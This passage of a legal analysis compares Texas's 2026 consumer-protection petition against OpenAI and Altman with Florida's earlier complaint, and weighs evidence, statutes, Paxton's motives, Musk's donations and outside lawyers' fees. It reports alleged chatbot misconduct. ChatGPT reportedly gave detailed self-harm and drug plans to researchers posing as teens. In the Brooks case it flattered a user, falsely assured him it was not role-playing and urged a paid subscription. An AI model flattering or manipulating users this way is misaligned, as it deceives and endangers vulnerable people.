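Most of the legal theories in the OpenAI petition come from Texas's earlier cases, but much of the wording comes from Florida's 1 June 2026 suit against OpenAI and Altman. The two most drastic orders Texas wants, a ban on minors and outside approval of new models, have no known source in Texas's earlier cases or Florida's suit. Florida asked its court to require OpenAI to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13, and to bar the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks.

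### Text shared with Florida

The table compares the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) with passages of the Texas petition that Smalley and Bot Mutiny quote.

| Subject | Florida, June 2026 | Texas, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in OpenAI's value | From about $17 billion to over $850 billion | From about $17 billion to over $1.4 trillion |
| Reason for the growth | "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users (including Floridians)" | The same phrase, with "Texans" |
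| What the defendants misrepresented | ChatGPT | "their artificial intelligence products" |
| Effect on minors | Addiction to "a tool that feigns human compassion" | The same phrase |
| Age checks in the free version | "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever" | The same phrase |
| Altman's 2015 remark about AI | More than halfway through | At the top |

Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

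The likely link between the two documents is Ashley Keller, a private lawyer. Florida's complaint lists Keller among the state's counsel, and Klibanoff reports that Keller also represents Texas. Nobody has said publicly who drafted the Texas petition, but this much identical text is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The five allegations that Bot Mutiny describes in the Texas DTPA count all match items on a list of ten practices in Florida's complaint, three in the same words and two in substance. Texas may allege more than these five, since the orders it seeks against compulsive features and dangerous tips correspond to two more items on Florida's list.

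Florida put the list in a count about unfair practices. Its consumer law bans unfair and unconscionable practices as well as deceptive ones, whereas the DTPA's general ban covers only "false, misleading, or deceptive" acts. The three allegations with identical wording fit the Texas law because each describes a false representation. The other two, about missing warnings and weak age checks, fit it less easily.

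News coverage of the petition quotes few of the OpenAI statements that Texas challenges. Florida's complaint quotes such statements at length, so it is the best guide to the evidence, although Texas may have added some statements and dropped others.

### Failure to warn

The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI's advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also alleges that OpenAI never warned users that the chatbot might suggest self-harm or violence unprompted, or that teenagers could become addicted to it.

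Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to show what the company knew. In the report, OpenAI acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to an unsafe request. This would help Texas under subdivision 24 of the DTPA, which requires proof that a seller knew the information it withheld. But it would also help OpenAI, because the company published the report. ChatGPT's chat window has also long carried a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Texas can reply that few teenagers read technical reports and that a notice about mistakes is not a warning about self-harm. Its best evidence would show that OpenAI's staff discussed a risk internally and never disclosed it.

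Some of the alleged dangers are uncertain. Florida cites a four-week study from the MIT Media Lab in which people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and socialised less, but lonely people may use a chatbot more. Florida's evidence on teenage addiction includes a study of Reddit posts about AI companion chatbots. The teenagers who wrote those posts chose to describe their problems, and many may have been using something other than ChatGPT.

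Texas has made similar claims against Snap and TikTok. According to Bloomberg Government, Paxton accused Snap of deceiving consumers about the harm that disappearing content, infinite scroll and autoplay can do to young users. Florida describes comparable features in ChatGPT, including its memory of past conversations, its flattery and its suggestions for what to discuss next. Texas also accused TikTok of hiding how addictive its app is. Both claims are close precedents for the allegation, but there is no known ruling on either.

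### Unsuitable content and weak age checks

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers in conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, the chatbot typically gave a cursory warning and then a detailed plan for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. Texas investigators used a similar method when they opened a Discord account posing as a 13-year-old.

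The complaint about age checks also resembles the Discord case. Texas objected that Discord relied on whatever birthdate a user typed in, and it now says ChatGPT's paid version asks for an age without verifying it. But Texas could contrast Discord's weak checks with Discord's slogans about safety. In its wording of the ChatGPT allegation, Florida cited no slogan or other statement by OpenAI. It alleged only that the company offers a dangerous product to children without adequate age verification.

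Weak age checks are deceptive only if the company has said or implied that they are strong. To succeed under the DTPA, Texas would have to connect this allegation to something OpenAI told parents. Its other option is the SCOPE Act, which may not cover ChatGPT and does not generally require a company to verify ages.

OpenAI can also argue that the test is out of date, because the study appeared in August 2025 and the company introduced parental controls the following month. Florida objects that those controls are optional. That may be fair, but a new test of teenagers' accounts would be more convincing.

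### False claims of reliability

The Florida Attorney General's Office quotes or describes a wide range of advertising, including:

- a campaign that shows ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm
- social media posts that encourage people to trust ChatGPT with managing their health care
- a July 2025 announcement that a version of ChatGPT surpassed humans "by a significant margin" on data science tasks
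- Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket"

Florida counters these statements with a large international study in which AI assistants, including ChatGPT, misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. Florida also describes how courts fined lawyers in California and New York $10,000 and $5,000, respectively, after ChatGPT invented legal cases for their filings. In a medical study, people who used AI chatbots were no better at identifying an illness than people who tried to diagnose themselves.

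Much of this evidence does not address the advertised claims. The 45% figure combines several companies' products and concerns news, which has little to do with running a farm. Florida offers no test results that contradict the data science claim. The fictitious cases are more relevant because OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for research that cites its sources. The medical study is the most relevant because it bears directly on the posts about health care, but Texas would still have to show that those posts promised more than the study found.

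The Pieces settlement is the nearest earlier case, but it concerned a published error rate. OpenAI's claim about data science is the most similar, because the company presumably has test results to support it. Altman's slogan is more likely to count as puffery. Texas would also have to test each claim against the version of ChatGPT available at the time, since the models have improved quickly.

### False claims of safety

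The Florida Attorney General's Office quotes OpenAI's statements that safety is "core to our mission" and, in a LinkedIn post, that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default".

The LinkedIn post closely resembles Discord's slogan "Safe by Default", which Texas attacked five months before it sued OpenAI. The TikTok ruling supports the same theory, because the judge found that a setting meant to filter out mature material did not work as advertised. Of the five allegations, this one has the firmest basis in earlier Texas cases.

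OpenAI promised less than Discord did, because protections can help to keep teenagers safe without always succeeding. Its statement is also harder to check, because ChatGPT's answers vary from one conversation to the next, while an investigator can see Discord's default settings by opening an account. A single dangerous answer would not prove the statement false, so Texas would need to show how often the protections fail. Texas will also have to establish the date of the post, which Florida's complaint does not give, because a failure in early 2025 is weak evidence about protections that OpenAI added later.

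#### The deaths and shootings

Bot Mutiny describes three incidents in the Texas petition:

- Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after allegedly receiving drug advice from ChatGPT. Texas cites a lawsuit by his parents.
- A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, after allegedly using ChatGPT beforehand. Texas cites a lawsuit by a victim's widow.
- A shooter who had allegedly had long conversations with ChatGPT killed people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province has sued OpenAI and Altman.

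The Florida Attorney General's Office also names Adam Raine, Joshua Enneking and Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide. It relies on lawsuits for Raine and Enneking and on a CNN report for Shamblin.

These accounts therefore rest largely on other people's lawsuits. One plaintiff's allegation proves nothing in another plaintiff's case, so Texas will need the conversations themselves. It should be able to get at least some of them, because OpenAI and the families probably have copies. Prosecutors read the Florida State logs before opening a criminal investigation, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

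Only Nelson's death is said to involve a Texan. The other two incidents can still be evidence, because OpenAI makes the same safety claims everywhere and a failure in Florida could help show that those claims are false.

Texas might do better with a claim about testing. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day, and cut months of safety testing to one week. According to Florida, Nelson, Raine and Enneking all used that model. If OpenAI told the public at the time that it tested its models thoroughly, Texas could compare that statement with the company's records, much as it compared TikTok's public rules with its internal ones. Texas would not have to prove what caused anyone's death. Florida accuses OpenAI of this deception, but the five Texas allegations that Bot Mutiny describes do not include it.

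### ChatGPT's own words

The fifth allegation is that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to earn users' trust. The Florida Attorney General's Office points to the chatbot's use of "I", its emotional language and its description of itself as a friend.

The nearest Texas precedent is the August 2025 inquiry into chatbots that posed as therapists, which led to no known lawsuit. Unlike a false claim to hold a licence, "I'm sorry to hear that" may only be politeness, and many users will understand it that way. Texas would have a stronger case where ChatGPT made a definite false claim that affected what a user did.

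Florida describes one such case, that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had not finished high school. He spent weeks discussing a supposed mathematical breakthrough with ChatGPT. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and ChatGPT assured him that it was not role-playing. It also told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

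This looks like ordinary consumer deception, in which a customer hears something false and then pays. But Brooks's experience is only one case, and Texas would need to find similar conversations with its own residents.

Texas is not known to have sued over a chatbot's own replies before the OpenAI suit. In the TikTok, Roblox and Discord cases, most of the harmful material came from users, so Texas challenged the companies' promises about it. Pieces sold software that generated text, but Texas alleged deception in the company's advertising.

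Suing over the replies helps Texas because Section 230 is a weak defence when the company's own model wrote the words. It could also raise the penalty, because if a reply can be a deceptive act, it is more natural to count violations by conversation.

The drawback is that OpenAI would have a better free-speech defence. A conversation about grief or mathematics is not advertising in the usual sense, so OpenAI could argue that the First Amendment protects it more than advertising, if a court accepts that a chatbot's output is speech. That argument would be weakest in a case like Brooks's, where the chatbot encouraged him to buy a subscription.

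### Ten counts in Florida, two in Texas

The Florida Attorney General's Office brought ten counts against OpenAI, all but one of them against Altman as well.

| Florida's count | Nearest equivalent in the Texas petition |
|---|---|
| 1. Unfair practices | DTPA count, which repeats several of the allegations |
| 2. Unconscionable practices | None |
| 3. Deceptive practices | DTPA count |
| 4. Violating the federal children's privacy law, as an unfair practice | SCOPE Act count |
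| 5. Negligence | None |
| 6. Gross negligence | None |
| 7. Strict liability for a defective design | None |
| 8. Strict liability for failing to warn | DTPA allegation of failure to warn |
| 9. Fraudulent misrepresentation (OpenAI only) | DTPA allegation of false safety claims |
| 10. Public nuisance | None |

In the fourth count, Florida treats a breach of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act as a violation of its own consumer law. The federal act protects children under 13. Texas does something similar with its SCOPE Act, which covers minors under 18.

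Counts 5 to 9 of the OpenAI petition are torts, civil wrongs for which an injured party can claim damages. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for the harm a defective product causes even if it was careful. Texas brought no tort or nuisance counts in the earlier cases.

No source explains why the OpenAI petition omits nuisance, negligence and product-defect claims. Texas may have left out nuisance because a Texas judge had dismissed its nuisance claim against Roblox in March 2026, but this is an inference and at best a partial explanation. The ruling gave Texas no obvious reason to avoid negligence or product-defect claims. Texas also already preferred the DTPA and the SCOPE Act before the ruling, having sued Snap under both in February.

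The burden of proof may be a better explanation. To win on negligence, Texas would have to show that OpenAI's carelessness caused an injury, and OpenAI could blame a user's illness or another person's decision to commit a crime. In its fraud count, Florida alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's safety claims. The DTPA lets the attorney general win penalties without proving injury or reliance.

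Texas might also have had to defend its right to bring the tort claims. Florida asserts that its attorney general may bring common-law claims whenever the public interest requires. OpenAI would probably have contested a similar assertion by Texas, and that dispute would have delayed the simpler claims. By leaving out the tort claims, however, Texas gave up the chance of the punitive damages that Florida is seeking.

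### Which states acted first

Texas was early to investigate chatbot companies but late to sue one:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Texas opens its first investigation of Character.AI |
| January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character.AI |
| 1 June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI and Altman |
| 3 August 2026 | Fifteen states, including Texas and Florida, write to OpenAI |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI |
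| 23 October 2026 | Texas sues OpenAI and Altman |

Kentucky's case showed that a state would sue a chatbot company, but it concerned a service built around fictional characters. No wording shared by Kentucky's complaint and the Texas petition has come to light. The Florida Attorney General's Office called its case the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman.

The eight states that sued on 14 October were Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. They filed separately in their own courts and alleged that ChatGPT had coached children to harm themselves, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for different age groups. The Texas allegations overlap with those of the eight states, but Texas cannot have taken the passages it shares with Florida from these suits, because Florida had filed more than four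 months earlier. The eight suits may have affected when Texas filed, which was nine days later. That would be very little time to write a 67-page petition from scratch, but the lawyers had Florida's complaint to work from.

The states were already in contact about OpenAI. Six of the eight, along with Texas and Florida, had signed the August letter about the Hugging Face break-in (Attorneys General of 15 states, 2026), which accused OpenAI of "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products".

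Texas had used the DTPA and the SCOPE Act together against both Snap and Discord before Florida sued OpenAI. So although Texas copied Florida's text, it seems to have followed its own legal strategy, fitting Florida's account of OpenAI into a type of lawsuit it was already filing.

### Altman's personal liability

Texas did not name a chief executive in its best-known earlier technology cases. The case names that ACC lists for the Meta and Google suits include only companies, as do the names of the Snap and Roblox suits. Naming a chief executive is therefore new for Texas, but Florida had already named Altman.

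Texas law generally holds an executive liable for a company's wrongful act only if the executive committed it or took part in it. In *Miller v. Keyser* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court held that home buyers could sue a builder's sales agent under the DTPA for false statements he made to them, even though he was acting for his employer. Altman does not sell subscriptions face to face, but he often speaks publicly about ChatGPT, and the same principle could apply to those statements.

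The Florida Attorney General's Office makes three kinds of allegation about him, and they are not equally useful to Texas.

Public statements are the most natural basis for a deception claim. The best example in Florida's complaint is Altman's remark about experts in your pocket, which is about ability, not safety. Florida did not include Altman in its fraud count, which concerns the claim that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe, perhaps because its lawyers had no false statement from him on that subject.

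Florida also says that Altman decided which features to release and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. If true, this shows that he was closely involved, but releasing a product too early is not in itself deceptive. The decision would matter more under the DTPA if Altman then approved advertising that described the testing as thorough, because overruling the staff would show he knew that description was wrong.

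The third group concerns honesty within the company. Florida alleges, for example, that Altman told OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, when it had not approved some of them. Much of this material comes from an April 2026 article in *The New Yorker*, so Texas would need documents or witnesses to prove it. It might damage Altman in front of a jury, but it concerns statements to OpenAI's directors rather than to its customers.

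Paxton's office could answer that the DTPA does not require a deception to involve consumers, a position that Bracewell and Syed attribute to the office. Texas would still have to show that the statement was part of trade or commerce, and a remark at a board meeting hardly seems to qualify.

### Why Texas did not use its AI law

TRAIGA, the state's AI law, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers some of the worst conduct alleged in the petition. Section 552.052 of the Business and Commerce Code forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime.

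Other provisions forbid AI systems designed to discriminate unlawfully, to infringe constitutional rights, or to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. Developers also may not intentionally offer a chatbot that imitates a child in sexual conversations. Some rules, including a ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour, apply only to government bodies.

The Act requires certain government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI. This requirement does not cover ordinary consumer chatbots, and the Act does not prohibit chatbots from claiming to have feelings.

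| | DTPA | TRAIGA |
|---|---|---|
| What Texas has to prove | A false, misleading or deceptive act | Development or use of an AI system for a forbidden purpose |
| Intent | Unnecessary for most claims | Necessary for the main bans on private companies |
| Time to fix the violation before a suit | None | 60 days after written notice |
| Penalty per violation | Up to $10,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 if curable, $80,000 to $200,000 if not |
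| In force since | 1973 | January 2026 |

Texas has not said why it left TRAIGA out, but the intent requirement is probably the main reason. The state would have to prove that OpenAI aimed to make ChatGPT encourage suicide or violence. The petition instead describes a company that released the product carelessly because it wanted to beat competitors and make money, and even extreme carelessness is not the same as intent to cause harm.

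Texas would also need evidence from 2026 to show a violation, because Nelson's death and the Florida State shooting both happened in 2025, before the Act took effect.

The cure period would also have made it harder to sue under TRAIGA. To file on 23 October, the attorney general would have had to send OpenAI written notice by 24 August, and OpenAI could then have blocked the claim by fixing the problem and documenting the fix. A company also has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. OpenAI tests its models before releasing them, so it would have a good chance of using this defence.

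TRAIGA's minimum penalty for a violation that a company cannot cure is eight times the DTPA's maximum. As with the biometric law, Texas passed over the statute with higher penalties and used the DTPA, under which violations are easier to prove.

OpenAI may still use TRAIGA in its defence. In that 2025 law, the Legislature chose to punish companies for chatbots that encourage self-harm only if they intended the encouragement and failed to fix the problem within 60 days. OpenAI can argue that Texas is using a 1973 consumer law to avoid both limits. Texas has a good answer where it can identify a false statement, because lying about a product is a separate wrong from designing it to cause harm. Its answer is weaker on age checks and unsuitable content, where it mostly objects to how OpenAI designed ChatGPT.

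## Disputes over motive, outside lawyers and the choice of targets

Paxton sued OpenAI eleven days before Texans voted on whether to send him to the U.S. Senate. Elon Musk, whose companies compete with OpenAI, was spending heavily to help him win. One of the state's private lawyers had defended Paxton at his impeachment trial. A false claim about a product violates the DTPA whatever the motives of the official who sues over it, so these facts don't settle whether OpenAI deceived anyone. They may affect whether the suit continues after Paxton leaves office in January.

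### Musk's money

Musk helped found OpenAI, fell out with Altman and now owns a rival chatbot, Grok. *Inside Elon Musk's massive Texas rescue mission* (Isenstadt, 2026) reports that in late August 2026 Paxton had no television advertising, while his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, dominated the airwaves. Musk's political adviser called a Republican fundraising group to offer help, and within days the party had $20 million for Paxton's advertising, half of it promised by Musk.

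Musk then gave that group, the Senate Leadership Fund, $75 million on 9 September and $83 million on 23 September. The fund is a super PAC, which can raise unlimited sums to support candidates but cannot give money to their campaigns. It set up a separate super PAC for Paxton, but Musk's donations also freed money for races in Kansas and South Carolina, so the $158 million cannot all be counted as spending on Paxton, and the true figure is unclear. *Elon Musk super PAC starts spending to boost Ken Paxton in Texas* (Hammann, 2026) reported that Musk's own super PAC had also spent almost $250,000 on the race by early September.

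A month after the second donation, Paxton asked a court to keep new OpenAI models from Texans until an outside evaluator approved them. That order would help every competitor of OpenAI, including Musk.

No public evidence shows that Musk asked for the suit or discussed it with Paxton. The timing also counts against the theory that Musk's money prompted the suit. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, and Texas signed the multistate letter accusing the company of unsafe conduct on 3 August, weeks before Musk's adviser made his offer. The money could still have influenced Paxton's decision to follow the letter with a lawsuit, or when he filed it.

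The fact that Musk competes with the defendant does not prove much either. He owns a car maker, a social network and an AI company, so he also competes with General Motors and Meta, and Paxton sued both long before the 2026 campaign.

### Grok

Critics have better evidence in Texas's failure to act against Elon Musk by the day it sued OpenAI, which Klibanoff reported. Musk's chatbot, Grok, had drawn criticism for letting users make pornographic deepfakes from photographs, including those of children, and California's attorney general had opened an investigation. Nathan Johnson, then the Democratic nominee for Texas attorney general, had already complained in August that Paxton "leaves alone anyone affiliated with Elon Musk", according to Axios' *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan* (2026). Paxton's office did not respond to Axios.

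The contrast has since sharpened. In November, two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Paxton is a Republican, so Texas is not one of the two states. No Texas action over Grok has surfaced, so the criticism still holds on the public record.

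Texas could have tried to use TRAIGA, whose bans cover AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. The Act requires proof of intent, which would be easier to show against a company that had built a mode for making nude images than against OpenAI. Texas would still have to show that the company intended to produce illegal images, since many nude images are legal.

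The office makes few of its inquiries public, so it may be investigating Grok privately. But Paxton announced his inquiries into Character.AI, DeepSeek and Meta's chatbots, so it would be unusual for him to keep an equally prominent inquiry quiet. Texas is also not known to have sued over any general-purpose chatbot other than ChatGPT, which makes its inaction over Grok less unusual than it appears.

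Paxton had taken Musk's side before. In November 2023 he opened a consumer protection investigation of Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported that ads appeared beside extremist posts on X, Musk's social network. In *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking his civil investigative demand because it found that the group was likely to prove he was retaliating against its journalism. The investigation began almost three years before Musk's donations to the Senate race, so it suggests shared sympathies more than a bargain.

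The Media Matters ruling also shows that motive can matter in court, because a state may not use its investigative powers to punish protected speech. OpenAI would have difficulty using the same defence, because Texas is suing over the company's advertising and product, not over criticism of anyone.

### What the filing dates show

Paxton was on a Texas ballot six times between January 2022 and November 2026, counting primaries and runoffs. The table compares those dates with the dates of thirteen of his best-known suits over technology and data.

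| Suit | Filed | Next vote with Paxton on the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Google (location) | January 2022 | Primary, 1 March 2022 |
| Meta (facial recognition) | February 2022 | Primary, 1 March 2022 |
| Google (biometrics) | October 2022 | General election, 8 November 2022 |
| General Motors | August 2024 | More than a year away |
| TikTok (two suits) | October 2024 and January 2025 | More than a year away |
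| Allstate | January 2025 | More than a year away |
| Roblox | November 2025 | Primary, 3 March 2026 |
| Snap | February 2026 | Primary, 3 March 2026 |
| Netflix | 11 May 2026 | Runoff, 26 May 2026 |
| Meta and WhatsApp | 21 May 2026 | Runoff, 26 May 2026 |
| Discord | 22 May 2026 | Runoff, 26 May 2026 |
| OpenAI | 23 October 2026 | General election, 3 November 2026 |

Paxton probably files with elections in mind. He filed seven of the thirteen listed suits in the month or so before a vote, although those months made up only about a tenth of the period. The list is incomplete, since The Texas Tribune counted at least two dozen suits against large technology companies in five years. But even if he filed all the missing suits at other times, more than a quarter of the total would still fall in the month before a vote.

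The attorney general campaigned on the suits. On the night he won the May runoff, he told supporters he had "sued some of the largest companies in the world" for exposing children to dangerous material. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told the Tribune that the issue is good politics and that "it just so happens it's a real issue on voters' minds".

Filing a case close to an election is not evidence that the case is weak. Paxton filed the facial recognition suit against Meta two weeks before a primary, and it produced one of the largest settlements any state has obtained from a technology company. He sued Discord four days before the runoff, and Discord agreed to change its product two months later. The runoff may have determined the week he filed, but the case did not originate with it. Paxton had been investigating Discord since 2024, and Nevada, Indiana and New Jersey had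 already sued the company, The Texas Tribune reported.

The same could be true of OpenAI. Eight states had sued the company nine days earlier, which would have given Texas a reason to file in October even without an election. Elections may also have affected some of those suits. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, sued OpenAI three weeks before she narrowly lost re-election. Suing an AI company appeals to many candidates, so the date of the Texas suit is not evidence that it was a favour to Musk.

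### The case for Paxton's choice of targets

Paxton's defenders can point to a long record that has little to do with Musk. Joanna Forster, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring who represents large technology companies, told The Texas Tribune that Paxton is one of the more litigious attorneys general in this area and has "also been winning". Her assessment is slightly generous, because Google settled after winning the most recent rulings in its cases.

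Democrats have pursued the same companies. California and New York lead a group of attorneys general from both parties who are suing TikTok, and California and more than 30 other states brought a joint case against Meta, according to Crowell & Moring. New York also served the subpoena on OpenAI on behalf of 42 attorneys general. Paxton often sues alone instead of joining such groups, but his cases cover much the same subjects.

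Given this record, Texas would quite likely have sued OpenAI eventually without Musk's involvement. But the record does not explain why Texas has announced nothing about Grok, since an office that sues so many companies for endangering children has more reason to look into a chatbot accused of producing sexual images of them.

### How Texas hires and pays private lawyers

The outside lawyers representing Texas against OpenAI include Ashley Keller and Tony Buzbee. Keller's firm, Keller Postman, has worked for Paxton since December 2020. Buzbee defended Paxton in 2023, when the Texas Senate tried him on corruption charges and acquitted him.

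The attorney general can hire outside lawyers without seeking bids or anyone's permission, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found. For a contingency contract, which pays the firm only if the state wins or settles, he must notify the Legislature and certify that neither his staff nor private lawyers paid by the hour can do the work. Legislators cannot challenge his decision.

If the state does get money, the firm's fee is the lower of two amounts:

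- an agreed percentage of the money
- four times the firm's ordinary bill for its hours

In the Meta facial recognition case, Keller Postman's 11% share of $1.4 billion was $154 million. Its fees and expenses under the hourly formula came to $97 million, so it billed the lower amount. One partner, Zina Bash, had been senior counsel on Paxton's leadership team before she joined the firm. She charged $3,780 an hour, so a day of six and a half hours cost the state $24,570, compared with the $641 it would have cost in her old job.

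| Case | Outside lawyers | Reported fees or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, facial recognition | Keller Postman and a second firm | $143 million in total |
| Google, location and biometrics | Norton Rose Fulbright | Could exceed $350 million |
| Google, online advertising | Keller Postman and The Lanier Law Firm | Contingency for Keller Postman, and a reduced hourly rate with a possible bonus for Lanier |
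| OpenAI | Keller, Buzbee and possibly others | None reported |

Paxton argues that his office needs outside lawyers. He told a Texas Senate committee in January 2025 that technology companies have "practically unlimited resources" that would overwhelm most legal teams. A contingency firm also pays for years of work in advance and loses that money if the case fails. Paxton's spokesperson said that these contracts had brought in more than $2 billion and that the state could not have gotten a better return.

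Chris Toth, who used to run the National Association of Attorneys General, said small states may need outside lawyers but large ones should have the people in-house. The Texas office employs more than 700 lawyers. Between 2015 and 2025, Paxton approved 13 contingency contracts, while Pennsylvania signed one and New York and California signed none.

Paxton signed no contingency contracts in his first five years either. He signed his first in December 2020, shortly after seven senior advisers reported him to the FBI on suspicion of bribery. The advisers then resigned or lost their jobs, including Darren McCarty, who was due to lead the first Google case. The federal investigation ended without charges. John Cornyn, a former attorney general, told ProPublica that the scandal drove good lawyers away. Cornyn was running against Paxton for the Senate at the time, but the timing of the contracts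 fits his explanation.

Political donations add to the suspicion of favouritism. Joseph Graham, Norton Rose Fulbright's lead lawyer on the Google cases, gave Paxton's campaign $5,000 three times, twice within 16 days of signing a contract with the state. The donations do not prove that he bought the work, and his firm is one of the largest in the country. Competitive bidding would have made it easier to tell whether favouritism played a part.

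#### What the lawyers gain from a settlement

McCarty argues that private lawyers have an incentive to focus on money, which determines their pay, and to neglect terms that would protect residents. Google's settlements partly support his argument. Its $392 million agreement with 40 states limited how it could share users' locations with advertisers and required an annual compliance report. Google said its Texas deal imposed no new restrictions. But Texas would keep about $1 billion even after paying a $350 million fee.

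The hourly limit weakens a firm's incentive to seek a larger settlement in very large cases. Keller Postman's $97 million fee equals 11% of about $880 million, so a settlement above roughly $880 million would have earned the firm nothing extra for the same hours. The limit also rewards a firm for spending more hours on a case.

If the OpenAI contract follows the usual formula, the lawyers would earn nothing directly from a ban on minors or a requirement for an outside evaluator. They would earn more if Texas gave up those demands in return for a larger payment. But the attorney general makes that decision, and Paxton accepted an agreement with Discord that centred on changes to its product.

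### Whether the same lawyers explain the similar petitions

Keller's work for both states very probably explains why the Texas petition shares wording with Florida's, but it explains less about the legal theories. Texas combined CUBI with the DTPA in both the Meta facial recognition case, which Keller Postman worked on, and the Google cases, which Norton Rose Fulbright worked on. That combination more likely came from the attorney general's office, or simply from the laws available, than from either firm.

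States may file similar petitions because they share lawyers or because their attorneys general cooperate, as they often do. The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October used largely identical wording.

Reusing a complaint may also help explain why Texas sued. A lawyer who has already written one can offer it to another state with little extra work and gain a second chance at a fee. Because copying takes few hours, the hourly limit reduces the profit from reused text but does not eliminate it. Florida caps contingency fees at $50 million and puts most such contracts out to bid. Texas does neither, so it could be the more valuable client. No source has reported who approached whom, or how either state is paying Keller. If Keller did bring the case to Paxton, Texas could have sued OpenAI without any prompting from Musk.

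### The election and the next attorney general

Paxton lost the Senate race on 3 November to Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate election in Texas since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). On the same day Johnson, a corporate litigator and state senator from Dallas, won the race for attorney general. When he takes over in January, he will be the first Democrat to run the office in almost 30 years (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset*).

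Since the election, Paxton's office has dropped almost two dozen cases, including suits against a Muslim civil rights group and a Catholic charity that helps migrants. Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson called such cases "political stunts" in a Texas Tribune interview, reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror as *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026). He said the office was dropping them so that he would not have the chance to do so himself. The Tribune did not name the OpenAI suit among the dropped cases, which is mild evidence that Paxton's staff think it can survive a change of party. However, the dropped cases it named were against nonprofits and individuals, not large companies.

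Johnson plans to review cases he considers politicised and to stop defending some Republican-backed laws, according to *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG* (Klibanoff, 2026). It is unclear whether he will review the OpenAI suit or keep defending the SCOPE Act in the federal appeal over its filtering duty. If he stopped defending the act, Texas would be less likely to get that duty reinstated.

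His other statements suggest that OpenAI should not expect much relief. He named consumer protection as one of his most urgent priorities, and he told Axios that within his first 30 days he would review the state's consumer, competition and employment laws and recommend changes for AI to the Legislature. New legislation could give Texas clearer rules for chatbots than the 1973 Act does, but it would probably not cover what OpenAI has already done.

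Johnson promised not to be "selective" in enforcing the law, and his treatment of Grok will be an early test of that promise. He also campaigned on investigating whether Musk gets preferential access to state contracts, according to Talking Points Memo's *New Dem Texas AG Campaigned on Investigating Elon Musk* (2026). If he sued over Grok, Musk could therefore accuse him of choosing targets for political reasons, much as Johnson accused Paxton.

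Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Iowa and apparently in Kansas, two states that sued OpenAI in October. The law firm WilmerHale predicts in *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026) that the new attorneys general will look more closely at AI's harm to consumers, so a change of party may not end those cases either.

Johnson could also keep the OpenAI suit but change the lawyers. He has reason to be careful about their fees, because Dan Morales, the last Democrat to hold the office, tried to steer $500 million in fees from a tobacco settlement to a friend who had done very little of the work. Morales later pleaded guilty to related corruption charges and spent three and a half years in prison.
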